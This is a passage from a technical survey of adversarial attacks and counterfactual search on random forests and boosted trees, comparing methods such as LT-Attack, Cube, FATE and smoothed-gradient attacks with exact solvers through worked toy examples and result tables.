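A method that beats Feature Tweaking may still make changes much larger than the smallest possible one. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) compared Feature Tweaking with an exact integer program on random forests of 100 trees. Feature Tweaking's L1 distances were 1.4 to 31.7 times the minimum on six datasets, and it found no valid example on two others. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) report that it failed on 41% to 93% of inputs across five datasets, also with forests of 100 trees. It never failed on Lucic and Haned's forests, so its failure rate depends heavily on the model and the data.

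Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, compared FOCUS with an exact program. They used random forests of only five trees and a housing dataset with eight features, again scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest possible change, found by the exact program, averaged .01 in L1 distance. FOCUS averaged .09, and Feature Tweaking averaged .11 on the 55% of inputs where it worked. Because these figures are rounded to two decimals, FOCUS's average change could be anywhere from about 6 to 19 times the minimum.

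That is a large gap for such a small forest. Part of it may come from the settings, since FOCUS has four parameters to tune. It could also come from nearby boxes that are too narrow for the smoothed copy to reproduce but that an exact solver finds.

Bilkhoo and colleagues also report a lower value for FOCUS (.55) than for the exact minimum (1.69) on a German credit dataset. The lower value is not a real advantage, because the exact program had to keep the categorical and ordered features valid and some of the competing methods did not.

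Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say that both FOCUS and Feature Tweaking are slow on large forests and often fail. Their published comparison includes only Feature Tweaking, which found no valid example on a 100-tree forest for handwritten digits, so it supports their claim only for Feature Tweaking. It is still unclear how well FOCUS works on forests with hundreds of features.

### The Smoothed Tree Attack

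Castiglione and colleagues designed their method, the Smoothed Tree Attack, specifically to test adversarial robustness. They divide the distance to each threshold by the feature's standard deviation as well as by $\tau$, so the same temperature can work for features measured in years and features measured in dollars. Like BIM, the attack then repeatedly adds the gradient of the loss to the input. Unlike FOCUS, it computes that loss entirely on the smoothed copy. Three additions adapt the attack to trees and tabular data.

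The attack adds noise because even a smoothed forest has nearly flat areas where the search can get stuck, and the nearest adversarial example may not lie in the direction of the gradient. At every step, the attack picks one feature at random and multiplies it by a number close to 1. Changing a single feature makes sense because each piece of a forest's decision boundary is at right angles to one feature's axis. Multiplying rather than adding keeps the noise in proportion to the feature's size, but a feature with the value zero gets no noise.

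Another addition saves time. The full gradient needs every node of every tree, and the number of nodes can double with each level of depth. The sampled version instead takes one random walk through each tree, passing each test with probability $q$. If the walk ends at leaf $\ell$, the tree's contribution to the gradient is

$$v_\ell \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} \nabla \log q_k(x)$$

again with $1-q_k$ for failed tests. The average of this quantity over many walks is exactly the tree's gradient. For tree A at (3, 5) with $\tau = 1$, the walk reaches the leaf that votes for class 1 with probability .269 and then contributes .731. Otherwise it contributes nothing, so the average is .197, as before. One walk per tree is noisy, but a forest averages over many trees. The method suffers badly at low temperatures. With $\tau = 0.1$, only one walk in about 22,000 would reach that leaf.

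The last addition replaces a uniform budget with percentiles. If $F_j$ gives the percentile of a value of feature $j$ in the training data, the perturbed value must stay between

$$F_j^{-1}\big(F_j(x_j) - \varepsilon\big) \quad\text{and}\quad F_j^{-1}\big(F_j(x_j) + \varepsilon\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a payment at the median can move to any amount between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Measuring changes in percentiles deals with features that share no natural scale, but the budgets in the experiments were large. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a payment at the median can take any value in the training data.

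### Results against query-based attacks

Castiglione and colleagues attacked boosted models and random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4. They compared the smoothed attack with NES, random noise, and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that builds new perturbations from the most successful ones so far. The table shows accuracy after the attack at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the smallest budget they used. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

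| Model | Dataset | Before attack | Smoothed attack, all paths | GenAttack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | German credit | 71.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
| Random forest | Adult income | 77.6% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Random forest | Breast cancer | 95.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Boosted trees | German credit | 75.3% | 42.3% | 25.4% | 41.5% |
| Boosted trees | Adult income | 85.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
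| Boosted trees | Breast cancer | 96.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

Random noise left the breast-cancer forest 89.9% accurate, so the attacks on that dataset succeeded almost entirely because they chose the right direction. On the income data, noise alone cut accuracy to 43.7%, so a budget of 0.2 is evidently large there and accounts for part of the attacks' success.

On the random forests, the three deliberate attacks ended within about three percentage points of one another. The smoothed attack took less than a tenth of the time of NES and less than a hundredth of the time of GenAttack. Sampling one path per tree made it another two to eight times faster and reduced its effectiveness by at most 1.6 points on the forests at this budget.

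The smoothed attack has access to every threshold in the forest, so it should do better than attacks that only query the model, but it mostly just matched them. Its similarity to NES is unsurprising, because NES averages the real forest's scores over random points around the input and so also follows the gradient of a smoothed forest. GenAttack was clearly stronger on the boosted model for German credit. Converted to success rates among correctly classified inputs, the results are 66% for GenAttack and 44% for the smoothed attack. Running only the smoothed attack, which is faster, would have missed about a third of the inputs that GenAttack could flip.

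The comparison includes no exact solver and no attack that searches the trees' leaves. The smoothed attack outperformed NES and random noise, but the results don't show whether it is the strongest attack available or how many of the surviving inputs were actually safe. Castiglione and colleagues set exact methods aside because testing in industry may involve hundreds of trees, thousands of features and millions of inputs. Their own forests were far smaller, and an exact check on a few hundred inputs would have been feasible. On random forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5, the integer program in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* took about 1.2 seconds per input on both the German credit data and the income data. That test minimized an L1 distance, but a percentile budget only adds an upper and a lower limit for each feature, which are easy to include in an integer program.

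Castiglione and colleagues also confirmed the temperature trade-off in experiments with values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, where the sigmoids were almost flat. On the German credit dataset, a temperature of 1 did badly because the adversarial examples for the copy no longer fooled the real model. The best value depends on the dataset, so an attacker has to search for it. A tester who skips this search may conclude that a forest is robust when the attack was badly tuned.

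The noise made less difference than the temperature. In a separate comparison on the random forests at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, adding noise lowered accuracy after the attack by at most 1.5 points, less than the variation between training splits on German credit and breast cancer. At this budget, noise helped the attack most on the boosted model for German credit, where it lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 36.3%, still well above the 25.4% under GenAttack.

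### Gradients as an obstacle in recent security work

Research since 2022 seems to have used smoothing more to train and explain trees than to attack them, and some recent security studies still treat the missing gradient as a barrier. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a defense for intrusion detectors, adds boosted trees to its pool of classifiers partly because gradient-based attack directions computed against them are "largely uninformative". Rajhans and Khawarev write that random forests and XGBoost cannot be trained on FGSM or PGD examples because the models are not differentiable, and use Square Attack examples instead. Both statements are true of the trees as trained, but anyone who can read the trees can build a smoothed copy and attack it with FGSM or PGD.

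## Searching through the leaves of the trees

A smoothed copy of a forest gives an attacker a gradient to follow, but smoothing can remove narrow boxes. Other attacks keep the hard splits and replace the gradient step with a discrete one, such as moving to a different leaf or crossing a threshold. The most effective of them, LT-Attack, takes a fraction of a second on many random forests to find a perturbation close to the smallest one that changes the prediction.

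### The nearest leaf of a single tree

In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow described a short attack on a single decision tree. It starts at the leaf the input reaches and searches the surrounding part of the tree for a leaf with a different class. It then changes the features tested on the way to that leaf so that the input ends up there.

Distance within a tree is a poor guide to the size of a perturbation, because it counts tests and ignores how far the input is from each threshold. In the toy tree for card payments, the payment of 205 dollars from a 12-day-old account reaches the "fraud" leaf. The nearest other leaf is the "legitimate" leaf under the same node, which requires an account at least 31 days old. The other "legitimate" leaf is directly under the root, and reaching it requires lowering the payment by only five dollars. If amounts run up to 10,000 dollars and ages up to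 ten years, and both are scaled from 0 to 1, the change in age is about ten times the change in amount.

For a single tree, the one-pass method of Chen and colleagues finds the exact nearest leaf with little computation. In a forest, moving the input to a different leaf in one tree changes only that tree's vote, so the attacker has to work out which leaves to change together.

### Changing one feature at a time

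Kantchelian and colleagues published a greedy attack alongside their integer program. It minimizes the number of changed features. At each step it considers every possible new value of every feature, makes the one change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and repeats until the prediction flips:

$$x' \leftarrow \arg\max_{\tilde x \,:\, \|\tilde x - x'\|_0 = 1} f(\tilde x)$$

The ensemble's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the number of values to try is finite. Running the whole ensemble on each of them would still be slow. A faster method, called symbolic prediction, follows every branch of each tree that the input could reach if at most one feature changed. At each leaf, it records which feature changed, the range of values that lead there and the effect on the score.

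The three-tree forest from earlier shows how this works. Tree A votes for class 1 if $x_1 \ge 4$, tree B if $x_2 \ge 6$, and tree C if $x_1 \ge 4.8$ and $x_2 \ge 3$. The input (3, 5) gets no votes for class 1, and the attack needs two. In tree C, the walk can change $x_1$ to pass the test $x_1 \ge 4.8$. After that, $x_2$ has to stay at 5, which passes the test $x_2 \ge 3$, so the walk drops the other branch. It records that raising $x_1$ to 4.8 or more gains one vote from tree C. Tree A gains a vote from $x_1 \ge 4$ and tree B from $x_2 \ge 6$. In total, raising $x_1$ to 4.8 gains two votes, the most any single change can gain, so the attack succeeds in one step.

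The walk visits each node at most once. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, the paper's formulas give about 59 million operations for the brute-force version and about 210,000 for symbolic prediction, ignoring constant factors.

Greedy steps work badly when features matter only in combination. If all three trees voted 1 only when $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \ge 6$ together, no single change to (3, 5) would gain a vote, so the attack would have no basis for choosing a first step. Kantchelian and colleagues used the greedy method mainly to generate more than 11 million training examples and to give their exact solver a good starting solution. They did not report how close the method's perturbations come to the minimum, and their results for random forests come from the exact solver.

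### Starting from the training data

Another attack, RBA-Appr, avoids searching all the boxes by checking only those that contain training examples from the other class. It finds the point in each box nearest to the original input and keeps the closest one. The attacker therefore needs the training data as well as the trees.

Suppose the training data for the three-tree forest contains two examples of class 1, at (7, 8) and (4.3, 7). The first lies in the box where all three trees vote 1, and the point in that box nearest to (3, 5) is (4.8, 6). The second lies in the box where only trees A and B vote 1. The nearest point there is (4, 6), which gives the smallest perturbation under L2. Without the second example, the attack would not search that box and would miss (4, 6).

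In Zhang and colleagues' tests on boosted trees, RBA-Appr came close to the exact minimum on only one of nine datasets. On breast cancer, with ten features, its L∞ perturbations averaged .247, against a minimum of .222. On diabetes, with eight features, they averaged .113, about twice the minimum of .056. On the MNIST digits they averaged .983, so at least one pixel typically changed almost from black to white, while the exact minimum was .014. This is probably because hundreds of trees cut the space of 784 pixels into very small boxes, so moving into the box around another image means copying most of what distinguishes that image. The search also slows down as the training set grows. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, searching 10.5 million examples took 55 seconds per input.

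### Random jumps to the edge of the budget

The Cube attack comes from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, the 2019 paper that also supplied the tree-by-tree bound. It needs only the model's scores, not access to the trees. With a fixed L∞ budget $\varepsilon$, it repeatedly picks a few features at random, moves each up or down to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the others.

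Large jumps suit a forest because tiny steps usually cross no threshold. With a budget of 1, Cube could first raise $x_1$ from 3 to 4, which gains tree A's vote, and then raise $x_2$ from 5 to 6, which gains tree B's vote. Each step improves the score, so the random search can find the two changes one after the other.

But a jump to the edge can pass over a narrow box. Suppose tree A voted 1 only for $x_1$ between 4 and 4.5. With a budget of 1, Cube could still reach (4, 6). With a budget of 1.6, it would try $x_1 = 4.6$, which is too high for tree A and too low for tree C. It would fail even though the smaller perturbation is still allowed. Bilstra (2021), in *FATE*, mentions the same restriction to the corners of the permitted region and reports that Cube's inventors found it did little harm in practice.

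### LT-Attack, one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues combined the leaf-by-leaf approach with the geometry of boxes. Their attack, LT-Attack (short for leaf tuple), starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves closer to the original input. At each step it considers every leaf tuple that differs from the current one in exactly one tree. It discards those that no input can reach or that restore the correct class, then moves to the remaining tuple whose box is nearest to the original. It stops when no such move gets closer.

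Suppose the attack on the three-tree forest uses the L2 norm and starts in the box where all three trees vote 1. The nearest point of that box to (3, 5) is (4.8, 6), at a distance of 2.06. Trees A and B each have one other leaf and tree C has two, so there are four possible moves.

| Move | Resulting box | Votes for class 1 | Nearest point | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A to its leaf $x_1 < 4$ | none, conflicts with tree C | – | – | – |
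| Tree B to its leaf $x_2 < 6$ | $x_1 \ge 4.8$, $3 \le x_2 < 6$ | 2 | (4.8, 5) | 1.80 |
| Tree C to its leaf $x_1 < 4.8$ | $4 \le x_1 < 4.8$, $x_2 \ge 6$ | 2 | (4, 6) | 1.41 |
| Tree C to its leaf $x_1 \ge 4.8$, $x_2 < 3$ | none, conflicts with tree B | – | – | – |

The attack changes the leaf of tree C and reaches (4, 6). From there, moving tree A or tree B to its other leaf would leave only one vote for class 1, and moving tree C back would increase the distance, so the attack stops at (4, 6), which is the exact minimum.

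The attack doesn't need to consider all four moves. The point (4.8, 6) lies on a threshold of tree C and a threshold of tree B, which keep it from getting closer to (3, 5). Tree A's threshold is at 4, so changing the leaf of tree A cannot help. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, any move that reduces the distance must change a tree whose box has an edge at the current point. The attack also keeps sorted lists of the box edges for each feature, so it can quickly work out what remains when it removes one tree's box.

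These shortcuts save a lot of computation. In a boosted MNIST model with 400 relevant trees of depth 8, each tree can have up to 255 other leaves, so there could be about 102,000 moves at each step. LT-Attack examined an average of 368 per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Each step takes about as much computation as running the model once, whereas HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT run the model 100 or more times per step.

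Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler kinds of move on boosted trees. One changes a single feature to push the point out of its box. This is fast but often gets stuck, because entering a new leaf may require changing several features together. On MNIST, it produced L2 perturbations averaging .229, against .108 for LT-Attack. The other moves the point into any leaf of any tree and accepts whatever leaf changes follow in the remaining trees. Its perturbations were smaller, averaging .081, but it took 23 times as long as LT-Attack.

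Trees trained on images often share thresholds, because a pixel has only 256 possible values. Crossing a shared threshold changes the leaves reached in several trees at once, and the full attack allows such moves. When the search gets stuck, the attack makes up to 300 attempts to escape, each time giving every feature a 10% chance of being changed. If an attempt gives a closer adversarial example, the search continues. It also runs from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result.

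### What the search guarantees and where it gets stuck

LT-Attack stops when no change to a single leaf gives a closer adversarial example. Some single-leaf changes may still bring the final point closer to the original input, but each of them restores the correct class. Zhang and colleagues proved that no combination of these changes gives a closer adversarial example either.

The proof uses the fact that an ensemble adds up its trees. Let $m > 0$ be the margin by which the wrong class is currently ahead, and let $a_t$ be the amount that the change in tree $t$ takes away from it. Suppose some combination of listed changes did keep the wrong class ahead:

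$$m - \sum_t a_t > 0$$

If one of the $a_t$ is zero or negative, the corresponding change alone leaves the margin at $m$ or more. If they are all positive, any single change reduces the margin by no more than the whole combination does. In either case, a single change from the list would have kept the wrong class ahead and brought the point closer, so the attack would not have stopped.

The guarantee covers only the moves on the list. Suppose the attack on the three-tree forest starts in the box where trees A and C vote 1, whose nearest point is (4.8, 5), at a distance of 1.80. Moving tree C to its leaf $x_1 < 4.8$ would bring the point closer but lose a vote. Moving tree B to its leaf $x_2 \ge 6$ would gain a vote but move the point further away, to (4.8, 6). Making both moves at once would reach (4, 6), at a distance of 1.41. But LT-Attack makes one move at a time, and the move in tree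 B is not on the list because it increases the distance. The search therefore stops at (4.8, 5), unless the random attempts to escape help.

On large models, the search may have to change the leaves of many trees at once to escape. Zhang and colleagues turned off the random escapes and compared the final leaf tuples with the exact solutions for their boosted models. On breast cancer and diabetes, at least half of the results matched the exact solution. On HIGGS, the median result differed from it in 23 of 300 trees, and they estimate that reaching the exact solution would typically take steps that change eight trees at once. Allowing such steps would multiply the number of tuples to check and make the attack much slower.

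### Results on random forests

Zhang and colleagues attacked nine random forests, using 100 test inputs for each and features scaled from 0 to 1. The only other methods they ran on the forests were Cube and the exact integer program. The datasets include F-MNIST (small images of clothing) and the web-spam, forest-cover and ijcnn1 benchmarks. The table shows average perturbations.

| Dataset | Trees, depth | L2: Cube | L2: LT-Attack | L2: exact | L∞: Cube | L∞: LT-Attack | L∞: exact |
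|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, 6 | 1.03 | .413 | .402 | .797 | .340 | .332 |
| Diabetes | 25, 8 | .260 | .151 | .146 | .159 | .111 | .103 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000, 4 | .439 | .207 | .194 | .135 | .130 | .121 |
| ijcnn1 | 100, 8 | .046 | .028 | .028 | .032 | .026 | .026 |
| MNIST | 400, 8 | .057 | .018 | .018 | .017 | .010 | .009 |
| F-MNIST | 400, 8 | .141 | .066 | .066 | .036 | .036 | .032 |
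| Web spam | 100, 8 | .005 | .003 | .003 | .004 | .002 | .002 |
| Forest cover | 160, 8 | .087 | .055 | .055 | .050 | .048 | .048 |
| HIGGS | 300, 8 | .015 | .009 | .009 | .008 | .007 | .006 |

LT-Attack's average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.07 times the exact minimum under L2 and 1.00 to 1.17 times under L∞. The 1.17 ratio comes from HIGGS, where the two values, .007 and .006, are rounded to one significant digit, so the true ratio could be close to 1 or well above 1.17.

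The L2 columns make Cube look weaker than it is, because Cube works only with L∞ budgets and its L2 figures are the L2 sizes of perturbations it found under L∞. On MNIST, LT-Attack's average perturbation is less than a third of Cube's under L2 but about three fifths of it under L∞. Under L∞, the two attacks tie on F-MNIST and differ by about 4% on the forest-cover data and the 2s and 6s. Cube does well on several of these forests for an attack that has access only to the scores. However, it is slower and less reliable than LT-Attack. Under L∞ it took from 18 to about 200 times as long, and on the breast-cancer forest its perturbations were more than twice as large.

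With 20 processor threads, LT-Attack needed between .001 and .084 seconds per input. The exact solver needed between .008 and 72 seconds. For the forest that separates 2s from 6s, the solver took only .071 seconds under L2, against .045 for LT-Attack, so there was little reason to use an approximation. For the forest-cover model, however, attacking 10,000 inputs under L∞ would take the exact solver more than eight days and LT-Attack about six minutes.

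The trees in these forests were at most eight levels deep, and those that separated 2s from 6s had only four levels. The random forest that Kantchelian and colleagues trained on the same two digits had trees up to 22 levels deep. Shallow trees have fewer leaves, so the forest has fewer boxes, which makes the problem easier for both the solver and the leaf search. Many random forests in practical use have much deeper trees, and these results do not show whether LT-Attack stays as close to the minimum on them.

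Zhang and colleagues also plotted success rates against the budget, but only for boosted trees, on the forest-cover data and F-MNIST. For the random forests they published only averages, which still limit how many inputs can need large changes. The exact L∞ minimum for the MNIST forest averaged .009, so at most a tenth of the inputs can need a change of .09 or more. A larger share would by itself push the average above .009. An exact attack with a budget of .09 would therefore succeed on about 90% of the tested inputs or more. The breast-cancer forest averaged .332, which is too high to infer much about success rates at small budgets.

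### Results on boosted trees

The comparison with more rivals covers boosted models only. The table gives average L∞ perturbations for six of the nine.

| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RBA-Appr | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .258 | .256 | .247 | .530 | .235 | .222 |
| Diabetes | .083 | .078 | .113 | .080 | .059 | .056 |
| MNIST | .195 | .117 | .983 | .056 | .029 | .014 |
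| F-MNIST | .155 | .065 | .607 | .038 | .028 | .013 |
| Web spam | .013 | .023 | .051 | .003 | .001 | .0008 |
| HIGGS | .009 | .012 | .099 | .005 | .004 | .004 |

LT-Attack had the smallest average perturbation of the approximate attacks on all nine datasets. Its extra starting points explain only part of its lead over Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. It was further from the exact minimum here than on the random forests, averaging more than twice the minimum on both MNIST and F-MNIST. Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RBA-Appr would probably also trail LT-Attack on random forests, because they face the same kind of step function there, but this experiment didn't test that.

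### How much the starting point matters

In the three-tree forest, whether LT-Attack finds the minimum depends on the starting point. Before changing any leaves, the attack runs a binary search along the line from the original input to the starting point and moves to where the prediction flips. From (6, 9), the search leads to the box where trees A and B vote 1, and the attack finds (4, 6). From (6, 5.5), it leads to the box where trees A and C vote 1, and the attack stops at (4.8, 5).

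Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, measured this effect on the same nine boosted models, using the first 100 test inputs of each. On every dataset except breast cancer, adding starting points kept reducing the average perturbation up to the highest number tested, which was 50 for images and 100 for the rest. On breast cancer, the attack had already reached the exact minimum.

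Pigmans then ran LT-Attack from 1,000 starting points per input and counted how many led to the exact L∞ minimum. The counts varied widely between inputs. On breast cancer, the attack reached the minimum from nearly every start for most inputs, and no input needed more than 50 starts on average. On MNIST, some inputs were just as easy, but for most the attack never reached the minimum in 1,000 attempts. Other inputs on MNIST and ijcnn1 needed an average of 50 to 200 starts. If an input needs 100 starts on average, the standard 20 have only an 18% chance of reaching the minimum.

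Choosing better starting points proved difficult. LT-Attack normally adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature. Reducing this to 0.2 made the results on breast cancer and MNIST look better only because the attack could no longer find a misclassified starting point for some inputs. On breast cancer it failed on about 10% of the inputs, mostly hard ones, and leaving them out lowered the average perturbation by around 15%. The advantage disappeared when Pigmans compared only inputs on which every version had succeeded. Moving the starting points further out helped on the first 100 inputs of ijcnn1 but not on the next 100.

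Pigmans also tried choosing starting points systematically. On the breast-cancer model, raising and lowering the ten features in every combination gave 1,024 starting points but worse results than 50 random ones. Starting from adversarial examples already found for similar inputs was more promising. After the attack had processed 100 other inputs, five reused examples did about as well as 50 random starts on breast cancer. The benefit was small on ijcnn1 and absent on MNIST, and Pigmans did not test random forests. Cascioli and colleagues got more consistent speedups by tracking which features tend to change instead of reusing the end points of earlier searches.

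### Borrowing a tool from software testing

A fuzzer looks for bugs in software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Modern fuzzers keep any input that makes the software run code that earlier inputs did not reach, and alter it further. Bilstra used this approach in an attack called FATE. FATE translates a tree ensemble into C++ code in which each split becomes an if-else statement. It then adds nested conditions that only misclassified inputs satisfy, each requiring the input to be closer to the original than the last. A closer adversarial example therefore reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

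The fuzzer's defining feature, code-coverage guidance, made the attack less effective. Every leaf is also a piece of code, so the fuzzer spent its time exploring leaves that did not help it find adversarial examples closer to the original input. On a boosted model for ijcnn1, an early version produced L∞ perturbations averaging .194 with this guidance and .059 without it. Bilstra therefore ran the part of the fuzzer that alters inputs on its own. This version keeps only the best adversarial example so far, changes some of its features at random, and accepts the result if it is still misclassified and closer to the original.

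The table shows the results for Bilstra's random forests under L∞. The version of FATE shown here does not use the thresholds or other details of the trees. Up to 500 inputs were available for each dataset, but the exact solver was so slow that several of its averages cover far fewer.

| Dataset | LT-Attack | Standalone FATE | Inputs where FATE succeeded | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .246 | .243 | 100% | .241 |
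| Diabetes | .071 | .070 | 100% | .069 |
| ijcnn1 | .052 | .054 | 100% | .056 (50 inputs) |
| Forest cover | .098 | .092 | 98% | .078 (50 inputs) |
| HIGGS | .013 | .015 | 100% | .008 (25 inputs) |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | .145 | .046 | 51% | .057 (50 inputs) |
| MNIST | .032 | .013 | 91% | – |
| F-MNIST | .046 | .056 | 93% | – |

On the breast cancer and diabetes data, where all three methods covered the same inputs, FATE came slightly closer to the minimum than LT-Attack. Its low averages on the digits are much less informative because they leave out the inputs on which it failed. FATE's forest-cover average leaves out only 2% of inputs, but counting those at a distance of .9, the cutoff above which Bilstra treats an attack as a failure, would raise the average from .092 to about .107 and put LT-Attack ahead.

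Random changes can, surprisingly, compete with a search designed around the structure of the trees, possibly because one random change can move a point into different leaves in several trees at once. In the three-tree forest, LT-Attack can get stuck at (4.8, 5), but a random change to (4.2, 6.1) gains tree B's vote, loses tree C's and reduces the L2 distance from 1.80 to 1.63. Further changes can bring the point close to (4, 6).

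FATE needs a very large number of queries to do this. It ran a boosted forest-cover model inside the fuzzer about 23,000 times a second on each thread and spent about two seconds per input, or some 45,000 queries. Only someone with a copy of the model could realistically make that many. LT-Attack was also much faster than FATE on small forests, taking about 0.002 seconds per input on the diabetes dataset.

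Bilstra's figures also show that LT-Attack isn't always close to the minimum on random forests. For the forest that separates 2s from 6s, its average was about 2.5 times the exact one, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.07 on their forest for the same digits. Part of the gap may come from sampling, since the exact average covers only 50 inputs. In the ijcnn1 row, the difference in samples makes LT-Attack appear to beat the exact minimum, which is impossible on the same inputs. But sampling seems unlikely to explain all of a factor of 2.5, and it would be unwise to treat LT-Attack's result as the minimum on a new forest without checking some inputs exactly.

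### Are random forests harder to attack than boosted trees?

Both sets of experiments include exact L∞ minima for random forests and boosted trees trained on the same data, so the two types of model can be roughly compared. A larger minimum means the model is harder to fool.

| Dataset | Forest, Zhang and colleagues | Boosted, Zhang and colleagues | Forest, Bilstra | Boosted, Bilstra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
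| Breast cancer | .332 | .222 | .241 | .196 |
| Diabetes | .103 | .056 | .069 | .063 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | .121 | .065 | .057 | .053 |
| ijcnn1 | .026 | .031 | .056 | .034 |
| MNIST | .009 | .014 | – | – |
| F-MNIST | .032 | .013 | – | – |
| Web spam | .002 | .0008 | .0036 | .0028 |
| Forest cover | .048 | .028 | .078 | .042 |
| HIGGS | .006 | .004 | .008 | .002 |
| Vowel sounds | – | – | .037 | .042 |

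The forest has a larger minimum perturbation than the boosted model on seven of nine datasets in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and on seven of eight in Bilstra's. Zhang and colleagues' two exceptions were ijcnn1 and MNIST, and later results differ on both. On ijcnn1, Bilstra's forest needed larger changes than the boosted model. Bilstra gives no exact figures for MNIST, but LT-Attack's perturbations averaged .032 for the forest and .025 for the boosted trees, the reverse of the order Zhang and colleagues found.

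The apparently consistent advantage for random forests is tentative, because neither experiment was designed to compare them with boosted trees and the two kinds of model were often tested on different numbers of inputs. Zhang and colleagues used 100 inputs for the forests and 500 for the boosted trees, or 50 where the solver was slow. Bilstra's exact averages often rest on 25 or 50 inputs for one model and up to 500 for the other. In the smaller samples, a few unusually robust inputs can noticeably shift the average.

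Accuracy is a more serious problem. The forest that Zhang and colleagues trained to tell 2s from 6s misclassified 3.7% of the test images. Kantchelian and colleagues trained the same number of boosted trees, at the same depth, on the same images, and these misclassified only 0.25%. Trees only four levels deep suit boosting, but they make a weak random forest because its trees do not correct one another's errors. The full MNIST forest also classified only 90.7% of test images correctly. A crude model can take larger changes to fool because it misses distinctions that a more accurate model makes, so the extra robustness may have come with a loss of accuracy.

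A fair test would use two models with similar accuracy and attack both on the same inputs with an exact solver. The 2016 comparison by Kantchelian and colleagues, which used images of 2s and 6s, comes closest. In that comparison, the forest and the boosted trees were both very easy to fool.

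## Attacks that only query the forest or borrow another model

LT-Attack and the integer program both require access to the trees, which someone trying to get past a company's fraud filter usually doesn't have. An outsider can instead submit inputs and study the forest's predictions, or train another model and hope that its adversarial examples also fool the forest. The success rate in this setting depends heavily on the choice of attack.

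### Why small differences show no slope

The version of ZOO that Rajhans and Khawarev test raises one feature at a time by a small amount $h$, estimates the slope from the change in the loss, and moves each feature up or down according to the sign of its estimate. On a tree ensemble, the original and raised inputs usually fall in the same box. The loss then doesn't change, so the estimate is zero and gives no direction.

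In the three-tree forest from earlier sections, tree A votes for class 1 if $x_1 \ge 4$, tree B if $x_2 \ge 6$, and tree C if $x_1 \ge 4.8$ and $x_2 \ge 3$. The input (3, 5) gets no votes. With $h = 0.1$, ZOO also queries (3.1, 5) and (3, 5.1), which get no votes either. The vote count first changes at $h = 1$, when (4, 5) and (3, 6) each gain one vote. These gains lead ZOO to raise both features, and a step of size 1 in each reaches (4, 6), the nearest adversarial example under L2 and L∞.

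A forest of hundreds of trees has many more thresholds, but most of ZOO's slope estimates can still be zero. Suppose a feature's thresholds are .005 apart and $h$ is .0001. The two queries then have a 2% chance of falling on opposite sides of a threshold, so with 48 such features ZOO would get about one nonzero estimate. That estimate would also be misleading, because dividing the jump by a tiny $h$ gives a steep slope even though crossing the threshold may change only one vote in hundreds. A larger $h$ crosses more thresholds but can jump over a narrow box.

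### Searching with scores or labels

Square Attack does not need a gradient. Much like the Cube attack, it changes a random group of features by the full budget and keeps the change if the loss rises. These large changes can cross thresholds that ZOO's small probes never reach.

Changing several features together also helps when no single change gains a vote, as when all three trees require both $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \ge 6$. From (3, 5), ZOO would estimate a gradient of zero even with a large $h$. An attack that moves both features by 1 in random directions has a one in four chance of reaching (4, 6) on each try, and a 94% chance of reaching it at least once in ten tries. If ten features all had to move the right way, the chance per try would be about one in a thousand, so random search on larger problems depends on the score improving along the way.

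With labels alone, there is no score to improve. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) gets around this by measuring how far the decision boundary is in a given direction $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq f(x)\Big\}$$

A binary search can find this distance using only labels. The distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns, even though the label changes abruptly, so an attack can follow its slope.

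The table shows the distances from (3, 5) for the original three-tree forest. An angle of 0° means raising only $x_1$, and 90° means raising only $x_2$.

| Direction | First point in class 1 | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (4.8, 5) | 1.80 |
| 20° | (4.8, 5.66) | 1.92 |
| 29° | (4.8, 6) | 2.06 |
| 35° | (4.43, 6) | 1.74 |
| 45° | (4, 6) | 1.41 |
| 60° | (4, 6.73) | 2.00 |

A search that starts at 35° can turn towards 45° and find the minimum. One that starts at 20° gets closer by turning towards 0° and stops at (4.8, 5), because it would first have to move further away to reach (4, 6). HopSkipJump instead estimates its direction from the labels of random points near the boundary, but it can get stuck at the same place. Zhang and colleagues say this is why attacks that follow the boundary do badly on tree ensembles.

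In tests, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump exceeded the smallest possible adversarial perturbation by much more on images than on tables with few features. On a boosted model for ijcnn1, which has 22 features, their L2 perturbations averaged about 1.2 times the exact minimum. On the MNIST digits, which have 784 features, they averaged 28 and 34 times the minimum.

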